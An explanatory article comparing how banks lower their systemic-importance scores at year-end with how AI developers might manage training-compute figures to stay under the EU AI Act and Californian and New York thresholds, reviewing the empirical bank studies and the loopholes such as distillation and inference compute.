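# Gaming of AI designation thresholds, and what bank window-dressing shows about it

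## How numerical thresholds designate banks and AI models

A designation threshold is a number above which a firm, or something it makes, falls into a legal class with extra duties. Regulators use these thresholds when a risk is hard to observe, like the damage a bank's collapse would do or the harm an unreleased AI model could cause, but some measurable quantity tracks it well enough. Since 2016, the world's most important banks have had to hold extra capital based on a yearly score. AI thresholds are newer. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and laws in California and New York use a higher figure. In both fields, a firm near the threshold can save a lot by landing just under it, sometimes without making anyone safer.

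### How a bank's score becomes a capital requirement

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is one whose failure would do damage far beyond its home country. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors agree on common standards, designed the method for identifying these banks. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 in response to the financial crisis, publishes the list each November, and national authorities impose the resulting requirements.

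Under the Basel Committee's standard *Global systemically important banks*, a bank's score measures how much harm its failure would cause, not how likely it is to fail. A cautious large bank therefore scores as high as a reckless one with the same business. The score combines 13 indicators in five categories, with each category worth 20%.

| Category (20% each) | Indicators and their weights | What banks report |
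|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Amount at year-end |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims (10%) and liabilities (10%) across borders | Amounts at year-end |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities towards other financial firms, securities outstanding (6.67% each) | Amounts at year-end |
| Substitutability (how hard the bank's services are to replace) | Assets under custody (6.67%) | Amount at year-end |
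| | Payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) | Totals for the year |
| Complexity | Face value of derivatives traded off-exchange, assets without an observable market price, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | Amounts at year-end |

To score a bank on each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample made up mainly of the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000 to get basis points. A bank with 3% of the total scores 300 on that indicator. Supervisors then take a weighted average of the indicators within each category, and average the five categories to get the bank's overall score.

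The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* includes a worked example of an invented bank, using 12 indicators because trading volume had not yet been added. The bank has exposures of €2,000 billion out of a sample total of €80,000 billion, which gives it 250 points for size. It scores 208.3 for interconnectedness, 391.6 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-border activity. It would score 836.6 for substitutability, because it looks after a fifth of all assets in custody, but the Committee caps that category at 500. The average of the five category scores is 282.5, which rounds to 283.

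Because the score is a share, it depends on what other banks do. A bank's score rises if it stays the same size while its rivals shrink, and no bank knows its exact score before the year closes.

The score then puts the bank in a bucket, a range of scores that carries one capital surcharge. The cutoff for designation is 130 basis points. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* gives the surcharges as percentages of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and other holdings adjusted for how risky each one is. Banks must meet the surcharge with common equity, the shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses first. The last column below counts the banks in the November 2026 list, as given in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

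| Bucket | Score in basis points | Surcharge | Banks in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The Committee deliberately keeps the top bucket empty, and would add a sixth at 4.5% if a bank ever reached the fifth, so that banks always face a higher buffer if they grow enough. Movement between buckets is modest. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reported that two of the 29 banks changed buckets in 2026, with BNP Paribas moving up from 1.5% to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG moving down from 1.5% to 1%. It also noted that the Federal Reserve sets the buffers of American banks itself. The Federal Reserve uses its own scoring method, which is usually stricter.

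The steps in the table matter most for how banks behave. A bank whose score rises from 229 to 230 basis points must hold additional capital equal to 0.5% of all its risk-weighted assets, which is €5 billion of equity for a bank with €1 trillion of such assets. The step at 130 points is larger because it brings the first 1% capital requirement and other duties. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025) lists these duties as a minimum stock of capital and debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails, plans for winding the group down in an orderly way, and closer supervision of the bank's risk management.

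Supervisors can override the scores by adding a bank that scores under 130 to the list or by moving a bank to another bucket. The Committee reserves this for exceptional cases, and it requires stronger grounds from a home supervisor that wants to lower a bank's requirement than from one that wants to raise it.

The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) required banks to report most items as they stood at the financial year-end, which for most banks is 31 December. Only payments, underwriting and trading volume covered the preceding twelve months, and these three indicators carry just over 13% of the total weight. The other ten, with almost 87%, measured banks on a single day that they knew in advance. Balance sheets at the end of 2024 were used to draw up the November 2025 list, which set the surcharges that apply from January 2027.

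In 2024 the Basel Committee consulted on a plan to have banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values, according to Finadium. On 16 October 2026 the Committee published final amendments to curb window-dressing, the practice of cutting activity just before a reporting date and restoring it afterwards, and opened a wider review of the method (Basel Committee, 2026).

### How training compute places an AI model in a legal class

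Developers train an AI model by running data through it in batches and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, after each batch. Each adjustment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model.

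There are two common ways to work it out, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak which the chips achieved on average. The other starts from the model. For large language models of the usual dense design (those that use all their parameters on every piece of text), compute is roughly

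C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trained the model. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes out at about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. The Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip are a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

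Regulators chose compute partly for convenience. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, and developers know it roughly before training starts because they have to plan for it. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

The AI Act defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video from text. Such a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because these capabilities can't be read directly off a model, the Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider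 shows otherwise. The Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, including compute used outside the main training run. The exceptions to this rule matter a great deal for models near the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to keep tracking it afterwards if the first estimate is below the threshold. The notification must state the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

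When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards that make a dangerous model safer are not grounds for removing it from the class. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class. It can change the threshold too, as hardware and algorithms improve.

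For the whole life of a designated model, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The provider also loses the exemptions that the Act grants to some open-source models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

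The corresponding figure in the United States is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure and takes effect in January 2027. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be in the European class but falls below both American thresholds. Because California's threshold is part of the definition, developers there have no presumption to rebut.

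### Why firms manage the number, and four ways they can do it

Suppose a firm would reach a value x without the rule, and x is above the threshold T. Any firm above T bears the full cost of the duties, D, however small the excess. Reducing the value from x to T costs the firm c, which grows with the distance between them. The firm gains from the reduction whenever c is less than D, so the incentive is strongest just above the threshold, where c is tiny. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can escape the European presumption by cutting about 5% of it, but one planning 5 × 10^25 would have to cut four-fifths and will probably accept the duties.

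Firms can also tell in advance when they are approaching a threshold. The Basel Committee publishes the cutoffs and sample totals so that banks can work out how their actions affect their scores, and AI developers plan their compute use months ahead.

Regulators want some of this. The Committee says the surcharges should encourage banks to avoid becoming more systemically important. If a bank sells its derivatives business and stays smaller all year, or a developer settles for a smaller and weaker model, the number falls because the risk has fallen, even if the firm acted only to save money.

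Window-dressing means moving measured activity away from the moment of measurement without changing the underlying risk. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) attributes a year-end dip of about €30 trillion in the face value of banks' derivatives to the G-SIB rules. Training compute isn't measured at year-end, so an AI developer would need a different tactic, such as releasing a model early and doing part of the training later.

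Firms can also move activity into a form that the rule doesn't count, while keeping its timing the same and its scale much the same. Naylor and colleagues cite a study of only six banks, in which banks close to a bucket cutoff reduced only the short-term loans that appear on the balance sheet and kept up those that do not. In AI, when a developer trains a second, "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, the Commission does not count the compute that went into the teacher. A developer could put most of its effort into the teacher and release only the student.

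The remaining response is a false report: the firm does what it always did and declares a lower number, or declares nothing.

From here on, gaming means changing the measured number to avoid a duty without a matching change in the risk that the number stands for. Timing, shifting and false reporting are therefore gaming, but a real reduction in risk is not. An awkward case is a developer who finds a more efficient method and reaches the same capabilities with half the compute. The number falls and the risk does not, but this is not gaming if the developer wanted a cheaper model and would have used the method anyway. The threshold does become a worse proxy for risk, and the Commission can use its power to adjust it.

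Lawyers also distinguish avoidance from evasion, as in tax law. Avoidance means arranging one's activities so that a duty does not apply, and reporting them truthfully. Evasion means escaping a duty that does apply, usually by hiding or misstating the facts. Window-dressing is avoidance, and moving activity to where it isn't counted generally is too. Some legal systems, however, let authorities disregard an arrangement whose only purpose is to escape a rule. Filing a false report is evasion. A provider that fails to notify the European Commission of a model over the threshold can face both designation and a fine.

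Whether leaving out compute counts as underreporting depends on the counting rule. A European provider follows the Commission's guidelines if it leaves out the compute of a teacher model, but it is underreporting if it leaves out the compute it used to generate private synthetic training data, which the Commission wants included.

The Commission also lets providers estimate compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Another could choose its assumptions to get 8 × 10^24 and stay below it. The two reports would look identical, and only the working papers, which the Commission expects providers to keep, might show the difference.

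A regulator's remedy depends on whether the conduct is legal. Investigators and fines can deal with evasion, but they are little use against a bank that shrinks its balance sheet at year-end and reports it accurately. That is why the Basel Committee, after calling window-dressing "unacceptable" in 2018, eventually rewrote its own rules.

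## How researchers found that banks lower their scores at year-end

Banks were shrinking their balance sheets at year-end long before anyone scored them for systemic importance. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) cites complaints about the practice from the years after the American Civil War, and a 1992 study by Allen and Saunders that documented it among American banks in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Even today, customers wind down their own positions before the holidays, and several other rules, including bank levies, stress tests and contributions to the EU's fund for failing banks, also use year-end figures. This makes it hard to work out how much of the year-end dip is due to the G-SIB thresholds.

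### Comparing banks near a threshold with the rest

The most thorough study is a working paper that Naylor and colleagues published in March 2024, alongside the Basel Committee's proposal to change its rules. It uses confidential quarterly figures that the Committee collected from 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, from early 2010 to mid-2022. Of the 70 banks, 24 had been G-SIBs at least once. Earlier studies covered either one region or only the years after the surcharges began to take effect in 2016, so they could not compare behaviour before and after the surcharges across the industry.

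The researchers concentrated on two items that banks can cut quickly. One is derivatives traded off-exchange, contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. In mid-2022 the 70 banks held derivatives of this kind with a face value (the sum used to calculate the payments) of €618 trillion, about 97% of the world total. The other is repos (repurchase agreements), short-term loans in which the borrower hands over securities as collateral. Repos have no indicator of their own but count towards several.

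For each bank and year, Naylor and colleagues measured how far the year-end amount was below the amounts one quarter earlier and one quarter later. The average dip in derivatives has been 9% since 2016, compared with 7% over the whole period from 2010. It averages 14% among the 36 banks with the largest trading businesses relative to their size, which the researchers call capital-market banks.

They then kept only the 17 of these banks for which the G-SIB surcharge is the one that applies. National authorities also set a buffer for banks that are important at home, and under the Basel standards a bank must meet only the higher of the two. A bank whose domestic buffer is higher gains nothing from a lower G-SIB score. The 17 banks that could gain cut their derivatives by 18%, and the ten of them that usually sat just below a bucket threshold cut by 22%. Those ten banks held €302 trillion of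 derivatives, almost half of the world total.

This pattern fits the idea that banks manage their scores, but large trading banks differ from retail banks in many other ways. Naylor and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally. The first group was the 15 banks whose scores were within 40 basis points below a threshold in at least half of the years. The second group was the other 55 banks, which were either above a threshold or far from one.

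The design works because the cutoffs are arbitrary. Banks that score 225 and 260 may do similar business, and bank levies and stress tests don't depend on which side of 230 a bank falls. If banks just below the cutoffs start to behave differently once the surcharges take effect, the surcharges are the most likely reason.

Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards the 55 banks kept cutting by about the same amount, while the 15 cut by more than 20% in 2019 and by about 15% in 2020 and 2021. Adjusted for size, business model, capital, country and which buffer applied, the estimated effect of the G-SIB framework was an extra 8 percentage points in the year-end cut by banks just below a threshold. The standard error is about 3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14 points.

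To turn this into a volume, they multiplied 8% by the €351 trillion of derivatives that the 15 banks held. The result is €28 trillion, which they round to €30 trillion. That is about 5% of the world market and about half of the year-end dip. They also checked whether other banks took over the business for a few weeks. If so, the year-end dip at the 55 banks should have become smaller after 2016, and it didn't.

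It is hard to think of another explanation that would make banks cut their scores at year-end, affect banks just below a G-SIB threshold more than others, and begin only around 2016. The evidence is weaker for 2020 and 2021, however, when the difference between the groups falls to about 5 points and is no longer statistically significant, as it was in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Naylor and colleagues attribute this to their fixed groups. Only seven banks were just below a threshold at the end of 2021, against 16 in 2017, so by then many banks in the first group had no reason to cut. The researchers argue that this makes their estimate too low.

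The printed regression also omits two terms that a textbook version would include, one for belonging to the first group and one for the years after 2016. It has only the combination of the two, so the estimate compares the 15 banks after 2016 with all other observations, whether from before or after. This would mislead if the two groups had always differed, but the yearly figures show no significant difference between them up to 2015, so the omission probably matters little.

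### How large the dip really is

The volumes are less certain than the comparison. Naylor and colleagues print their measure of window-dressing as

W = [(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] / [0.5 × (Q3 + Q1)] × 100

where Q4 is the amount at year-end, Q3 the amount one quarter earlier and Q1 the amount one quarter later.

The formula adds the gaps between the December figure and those for September and March, then divides by the average of the September and March figures. The score is therefore always exactly twice December's shortfall against that average. For example, an invented bank with derivatives of 100 in September, 90 in December and 100 in March has two gaps of 10 and an average of 100, so it scores 20%, although its December figure is only 10% below its neighbours. If the March figure were 110, the gaps would be 10 and 20, the average 105 and the score 28.6%, while the true shortfall would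 be 14.3%.

In the text of the paper, the authors treat the score as a plain percentage fall. They describe a score of 9 as activity 9% lower than in the adjacent quarters, and they convert a score of 20 in 2019 into a drop of €70 trillion. In a note on outliers, they also explain a score of −100 as a bank that more than doubled its activity at year-end. Under the printed formula, a bank would reach −100 with a rise of only 50%. Either the authors left out a factor of one half when they typed the formula, or the volumes they quote are twice as large as they should be.

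| Group of banks, since 2016 | Banks | Dip as published | Dip if the authors used the formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 70 | 9% | 4.5% |
| Capital-market banks | 36 | 14% | 7% |
| Of these, banks for which the G-SIB surcharge matters | 17 | 18% | 9% |
| Of these, banks usually just below a threshold | 10 | 22% | 11% |

The paper's robustness checks help a little. Three of them avoid the doubling by comparing the year-end amount with the previous quarter, the middle of the year, or the average of the first three quarters. With these measures, the estimated effect of the framework is 6, 6 and 8 percentage points, or between €21 trillion and €28 trillion. But they leave out what happens after year-end, so they would count a bank that shrank for good as a window-dresser.

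Most of the findings would hold even if the scores were doubled, because every bank's score would be doubled alike. The ranking of the groups, the statistical significance and the share of the dip due to the framework would stay the same. But the sizes would change. If the formula is right as printed, the 8 points become 4 and the €30 trillion becomes about €14 trillion, so the figure is best quoted as a range.

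### Why banks just above a threshold cut less

Naylor and colleagues plotted the year-end dip in each bank's score against where the bank could expect to land relative to the cutoffs. Banks that expected to land just below a cutoff lowered their scores the most, and banks that expected to land just above one lowered theirs much less. On a simple view of costs and benefits, the banks just above a cutoff should have lowered their scores the most.

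They suggest that a bank just above a cutoff expects supervisors to override its score if it drops below. A bank that cuts its score from 232 to 228 might be put back in the higher bucket after turning away business, while one that drifts up from 228 to 232 can't count on supervisors to move it down. Because scores are relative, a bank also doesn't know exactly where it will finish, so it cuts by more than it seems to need.

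Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers estimated each bank's expected position, though they did not test this. They took the bank's last official score, itself a year-end figure, and adjusted it for growth and exchange rates. If the cutoff is 230, a bank that would score 235 on an ordinary day but cuts to 225 every December appears in the data as five points below the cutoff instead of five points above. Some of the banks "just below" would then be the same banks that the simple view places just above. The final scores fit this explanation, as the banks that cut most did end up just under a threshold.

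However, cutting derivatives alone lowers a bank's overall score only a little. A bank with 5% of the sample's derivatives scores 500 on that indicator. If it cuts them by a fifth and other banks change nothing, its indicator score falls by 100 points, but its overall score falls by only 6.7 because the indicator has a weight of 6.67%. A bank 30 points above a cutoff would have to cut many other things as well to get below it, and may well decide not to.

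The results also depend on which band of scores counts as "near" a threshold. The estimated effect is 12 percentage points with a band from 30 points below a threshold up to the threshold, and 8 with the authors' preferred band, which starts at 40 below. A band of 25 points on either side gives 4, which isn't statistically significant, and a band from 20 below to 15 above gives zero. The effect disappears as banks above the threshold enter the group, as expected if those banks don't window-dress. But the authors chose their band after looking at the scatter of dips, so the main estimate benefits somewhat from hindsight. They also overstate the agreement between bands when they say that all of them give similar results.

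Research at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is less conclusive. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025) compared G-SIBs with other large international banks and found that G-SIBs cut their exposures at year-end by about twice as much, then reversed the cuts early in the new year. An earlier brief on the same project, *How the design of own funds requirements can influence banks' behaviour* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2024), describes eight years of data on five measures: total assets, debt securities outstanding, derivatives, assets without an observable price, and securities held for trading or sale.

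The pattern was strongest among banks that already had a high surcharge and those near a bucket threshold. Pliszka and Schlam count a bank as near a threshold if it is close to either a higher or a lower requirement, so the group includes banks just above a cutoff. Their result is consistent with that of Naylor and colleagues, since most of the effect could still come from banks just below a cutoff. But it does mean that a regulator shouldn't assume that firms just over a line have stopped trying to get back under it.

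### How many banks escaped a higher requirement

Derivatives are only one of 13 indicators, and Garcia and colleagues wanted to know whether year-end cuts are large enough in total to change a bank's legal position. Banks get an official score only once a year, so the researchers estimated scores for each quarter from the end of 2014 to March 2020. They used the detailed reports that 166 EU banks file with their supervisors, which contain close matches for the ten indicators that the Committee measures at year-end. They then compared each official year-end score with their estimates for the previous September and the following March.

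Up to 13 banks would have faced tougher requirements in at least one year if supervisors had scored them at one of those other dates. Three would have joined the G-SIB list, and ten would have moved to a higher bucket. Garcia and colleagues estimate the saving at more than €31 billion of equity a year, or 0.6% of the 13 banks' risk-weighted assets.

The figure of 13 banks is an upper limit. Ten of them showed clear window-dressing at least once, meaning that their score dropped at year-end and recovered by March, and six of those ten did so at every year-end from 2015 to 2019. The other three had a higher score on only one side of the year-end, so they may just have been shrinking or growing. Two of those three are among the banks that seemed to escape designation. The evidence that some banks avoid a higher bucket is therefore much firmer than the evidence that banks avoid designation, for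 which there is one clear case.

The estimates also involve some guesswork, because a score is a bank's share of a world total that the Committee publishes only for year-ends. Garcia and colleagues drew a straight line between those totals to estimate the quarters in between. If banks outside the EU also cut their balance sheets in December, the true totals for September and March would be higher than these estimates, and the EU banks' scores would be lower. They tested an extreme case in which every world total falls by 15% in the last quarter, and the count of banks fell only from 13 to 11. The count was more sensitive when they replaced the official year-end scores with their own estimates to compare like with like. Nine banks then changed bucket, but only five did in the extreme case.

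The year-end cuts were large enough to move some banks into a lower bucket. Scores fell by about 5 basis points across the whole sample, by about 4 more at banks large enough to report to the Basel Committee, and by a further 12 at G-SIBs, for a total of about 20 points at a typical G-SIB. Some G-SIBs' scores fell by more than 70 points, and a bucket is 100 points wide. The deepest cuts were in loans to other financial firms, deposits from them, and derivatives.

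G-SIBs with thin capital lowered their scores the most. If a bank was in the bottom quarter of the sample on either of two standard capital ratios, its score fell by an additional 22 to 27 points, or about 37 if it was low on both. These larger drops may not all be a response to the G-SIB rules. A smaller balance sheet also improves a bank's capital ratios, so a thinly capitalised bank would have reason to shrink in December even without a surcharge.

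Each bank's score is its share of the total across banks, so when large trading banks window-dress, they also raise the score of a rival that lends mainly to households and businesses and so can't shrink its loan book for just a few weeks. That score then overstates the rival's importance, and the rival has a stronger reason to lower it.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, reached similar conclusions about the ranking of banks. They found larger year-end reductions among banks with more to gain and banks whose balance sheets are easier to adjust. In an earlier version, which covered about half as many banks as Garcia and colleagues did, the year-end fall was 3 basis points for banks that report to the Committee and a further 8 for G-SIBs. A European Central Bank review (ECB, 2023) gives a range of 6 to 20 basis points for the effect of year-end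 data across the studies then available.

### Evidence from American derivatives and European repos

American G-SIBs seem to lower fewer indicators at year-end. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, looked at how each indicator changes in the fourth quarter, which determines the surcharge. In the data the Federal Reserve published with their note, the face value of derivatives falls by a statistically significant 13.4%. Total exposures fall by just 0.8% and securities held for trading or sale by 2.6%, and neither change is significant.

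Berry, Khan and Rezende (2021) reported in the longer version of the study, *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?*, that the drop is larger at G-SIBs than at other American banks, that it grew after the surcharges came in, and that interest rate swaps account for most of it. In these swaps, one party makes fixed interest payments and the other makes payments that move with the market. Comparing G-SIBs with other banks gives weaker evidence than comparing banks on either side of a threshold, because G-SIBs are a different kind of bank and other new rules began to apply to them in the same years.

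Naylor and colleagues found much weaker evidence of window-dressing in repos. Their estimate for banks just below a threshold was 13 percentage points, larger than for derivatives but significant only at the 10% level. When they restricted the sample to banks with more than €400 billion or €800 billion of assets, the estimates were 7 and 11 points, and neither was significant. In the raw data, banks far from a threshold cut their repos more than those close to one.

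The authors think that quarterly data are too coarse for the repo market. A bank can let a repo lapse overnight, so cutting repos costs little, and many banks do it whether or not they are near a cutoff. Bassi, Behn, Grill and Waibel had daily data for their 2023 study. According to Naylor and colleagues, the study found that EU banks' repo volumes fall by about 12.5% in the last days of an ordinary quarter and by 25% at year-end.

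In the same study, banks near a cutoff reduced only the repos that count towards their scores, and they did so in the last four days of the year. G-SIBs further from a cutoff kept all their repos steady. A general shortage of customers would have reduced both the repos that count and those that don't, so this is the most direct sign of intent in any of these studies. But the sample was three banks near a cutoff and three that weren't, all observed after 2016, so one or two unusual banks could produce the result.

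### Is it just the calendar?

Banks reply that business is quiet at year-end. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, makes this argument most directly in its post *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*. The Forum examined American data for 2018 to 2023 and concluded that they did not make a clear and incontrovertible case for systematic window-dressing. It pointed instead to economic forces that may affect G-SIBs and other banks alike. Its members have a direct interest in the answer, since regulators were considering daily measurement, and the Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)*, would amend the American surcharge.

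The objection has academic support too. Garcia and colleagues cite Kotomin and Winters, who argued in 2006 that banks that shrink at the end of a quarter are only responding to customers who want to hold cash then. Derivatives also have a seasonal pattern, because banks periodically cancel offsetting contracts to reduce risk and do some of this near year-end.

Seasonal effects certainly explain part of the dip. The banks in Naylor and colleagues' study were already cutting derivatives by about 5% at year-end before the surcharges took effect, and the researchers estimate that about half of the later dip has nothing to do with the G-SIB framework. But seasonal effects can't easily explain why the dip, which had been much the same for banks just below a cutoff and for the rest, then roughly tripled in the first group and stayed the same in the second. The Forum's data begin in 2018, so they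 can't be used to make this comparison with earlier years.

The comparison with earlier years also lacks a clean starting date. Surcharges lag balance sheets by about two years, so the balance sheets of December 2014 and December 2015 already influenced the surcharges for 2017 and 2018. Naylor and colleagues count both dates as "before". If banks had begun to respond by then, the study understates the effect, and the gap between the two groups does turn positive from about 2015. Garcia and colleagues found ten banks with a more favourable bucket at the end of 2014 and ten at the end of 2015, slightly more than in any later year. Either early window-dressing or an older seasonal habit could explain those numbers.

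Naylor and colleagues also had no figures for euro area banks from before the end of 2014, and three of the 15 banks in their near-threshold group reported nothing before 2015. The claim that the two groups behaved alike before the surcharges therefore rests mostly on data from American, British, Canadian and Japanese banks.

Researchers have also compared banks that face the same dates under different measurement rules. Banks must meet a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital relative to total exposures, and countries have measured it differently. EU banks could use their positions on the last day of the quarter, while some other countries required an average of daily positions. Naylor and colleagues report that Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren found EU banks withdrawing from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. All of these banks faced the same date and much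 the same customers, so the way regulators measured the ratio is the obvious explanation. The 1992 study by Allen and Saunders had already found that much of the window-dressing of capital ratios in the United States disappeared after regulators made more use of quarterly averages. Neither finding concerns G-SIB scores, but both show banks responding to the measurement date itself.

None of these studies contains an internal memo or an instruction to traders, so the Forum is right that nobody has produced that kind of direct evidence. This matters for assigning blame, but less for the accuracy of the score. If a bank's customers leave every December and return in January, the bank is still larger for the rest of the year than its score suggests, and it holds too little capital for the risk it poses on most days. Garcia and colleagues argue that year-end data distort the assessment whatever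 the cause of the dip.

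## Which of the bank findings apply to training compute

Banks could window-dress because their scores depended mostly on one known day and in January they could cheaply resume the business they had cut. Training compute has neither feature, so the best-documented finding about banks, the year-end dip, doesn't apply to it. Some of the other findings apply in part. The table matches each kind of bank behaviour with its nearest counterpart in AI.

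| What banks do | Nearest counterpart in AI | Does the evidence carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut derivatives at year-end and rebuild them in January | None, because a developer can't take back compute it has used | Not at all |
| Cut most when they expect to land just below a cutoff | Planning a training run to end just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Partly |
| Drop the short-term loans that count towards the score and keep those that don't | Moving work into forms that the rule doesn't count | Partly |
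| Time their activity around a known date | Choosing when to finish or notify a model, and whether to call it a new one | Partly |
| Cut less when just above a cutoff, perhaps because they expect supervisors to override the score | Expecting the Commission to designate a model that is below the threshold | Partly |
| Raise rivals' scores by shrinking | None while the threshold is a fixed number | Not at all |
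| Lower an amount that supervisors read on one known day | Lowering a count of users taken on one known day | Fully |
| Lower an amount for one year's assessment | Pushing sales into January to stay under an annual revenue threshold | Partly |

### Why training compute has no year-end dip

Training compute is a running total. If a developer uses r(t) FLOP on day t, its total so far is

C(t) = r(1) + r(2) + ... + r(t)

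Cumulative training compute, C(t), never falls because the rate of computation, r(t), is never negative. Once a training run has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer can't get back under 10^25 by switching off its chips for a day. It can only report a lower figure by leaving some of the work out of the count or misreporting the total.

The three indicators that banks add up over the year are the closest thing to compute in the G-SIB score. Neither Naylor and colleagues nor Garcia and colleagues tested whether banks manage those totals. The totals also reset to zero at the start of each year, whereas a model's compute never resets.

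Reversing a training decision is also expensive. A bank that lets a repo lapse gives up a few days' income, but a developer that stops a run early has a weaker model until it pays for more training. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is hard to game partly because, with the same architecture and training method, less compute generally means a less capable and therefore less dangerous model.

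Their argument is convincing for large cuts but not for small ones. Trimming a run from just above the threshold to just below it isn't gaming, because it slightly reduces risk as well as compute. But it leaves a model outside the class that is almost as capable as one inside it.

Researchers could recognise window-dressing at banks because the business that banks cut at year-end came back by March. A training run's compute total shows no similar rebound. A developer could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a 10^25 threshold, because it trimmed the run to avoid the duties, ran out of money, or moved some of the work out of the count. A regulator couldn't tell which from the number alone.

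### What carries over near a threshold

Banks and AI developers have the same incentive near a threshold, so it matters how many developers are close to the line. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 33 published models with estimated training compute at or above 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. Six of them, including Mistral Large and Aramco's Metabrain, are between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25. The largest estimate is 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, and xAI would have had to cut about 98% of that compute to get under the European threshold. The incentive to stay under it therefore applies mostly to developers some way behind the leaders. The American threshold of 10^26 was much closer to what the leaders were using in 2025.

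Banks near a cutoff also moved business out of the count, although the evidence comes from only six banks. Developers can do the same in several ways, such as distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also discuss inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers a request. Neither the AI Act nor the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, counted it towards the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually train with about 100 times less compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal, but they say that such estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

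The developer pays for the extra inference with every answer, so the tactic is expensive for a popular model. Many developers use more inference compute anyway because it makes their models better at reasoning. Measured training compute can therefore fall for ordinary commercial reasons, which is the same difficulty that the quiet weeks before Christmas caused in the bank studies.

Developers also have some control over timing. In another paper called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training run that they will exceed a threshold. A developer could plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, notify nobody, and later decide to extend it past the threshold. It would then have to notify the Commission, so it would gain only a delay. By contrast, a bank that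 lowers its score on 31 December keeps the lower requirement for a full year and can try again the following December.

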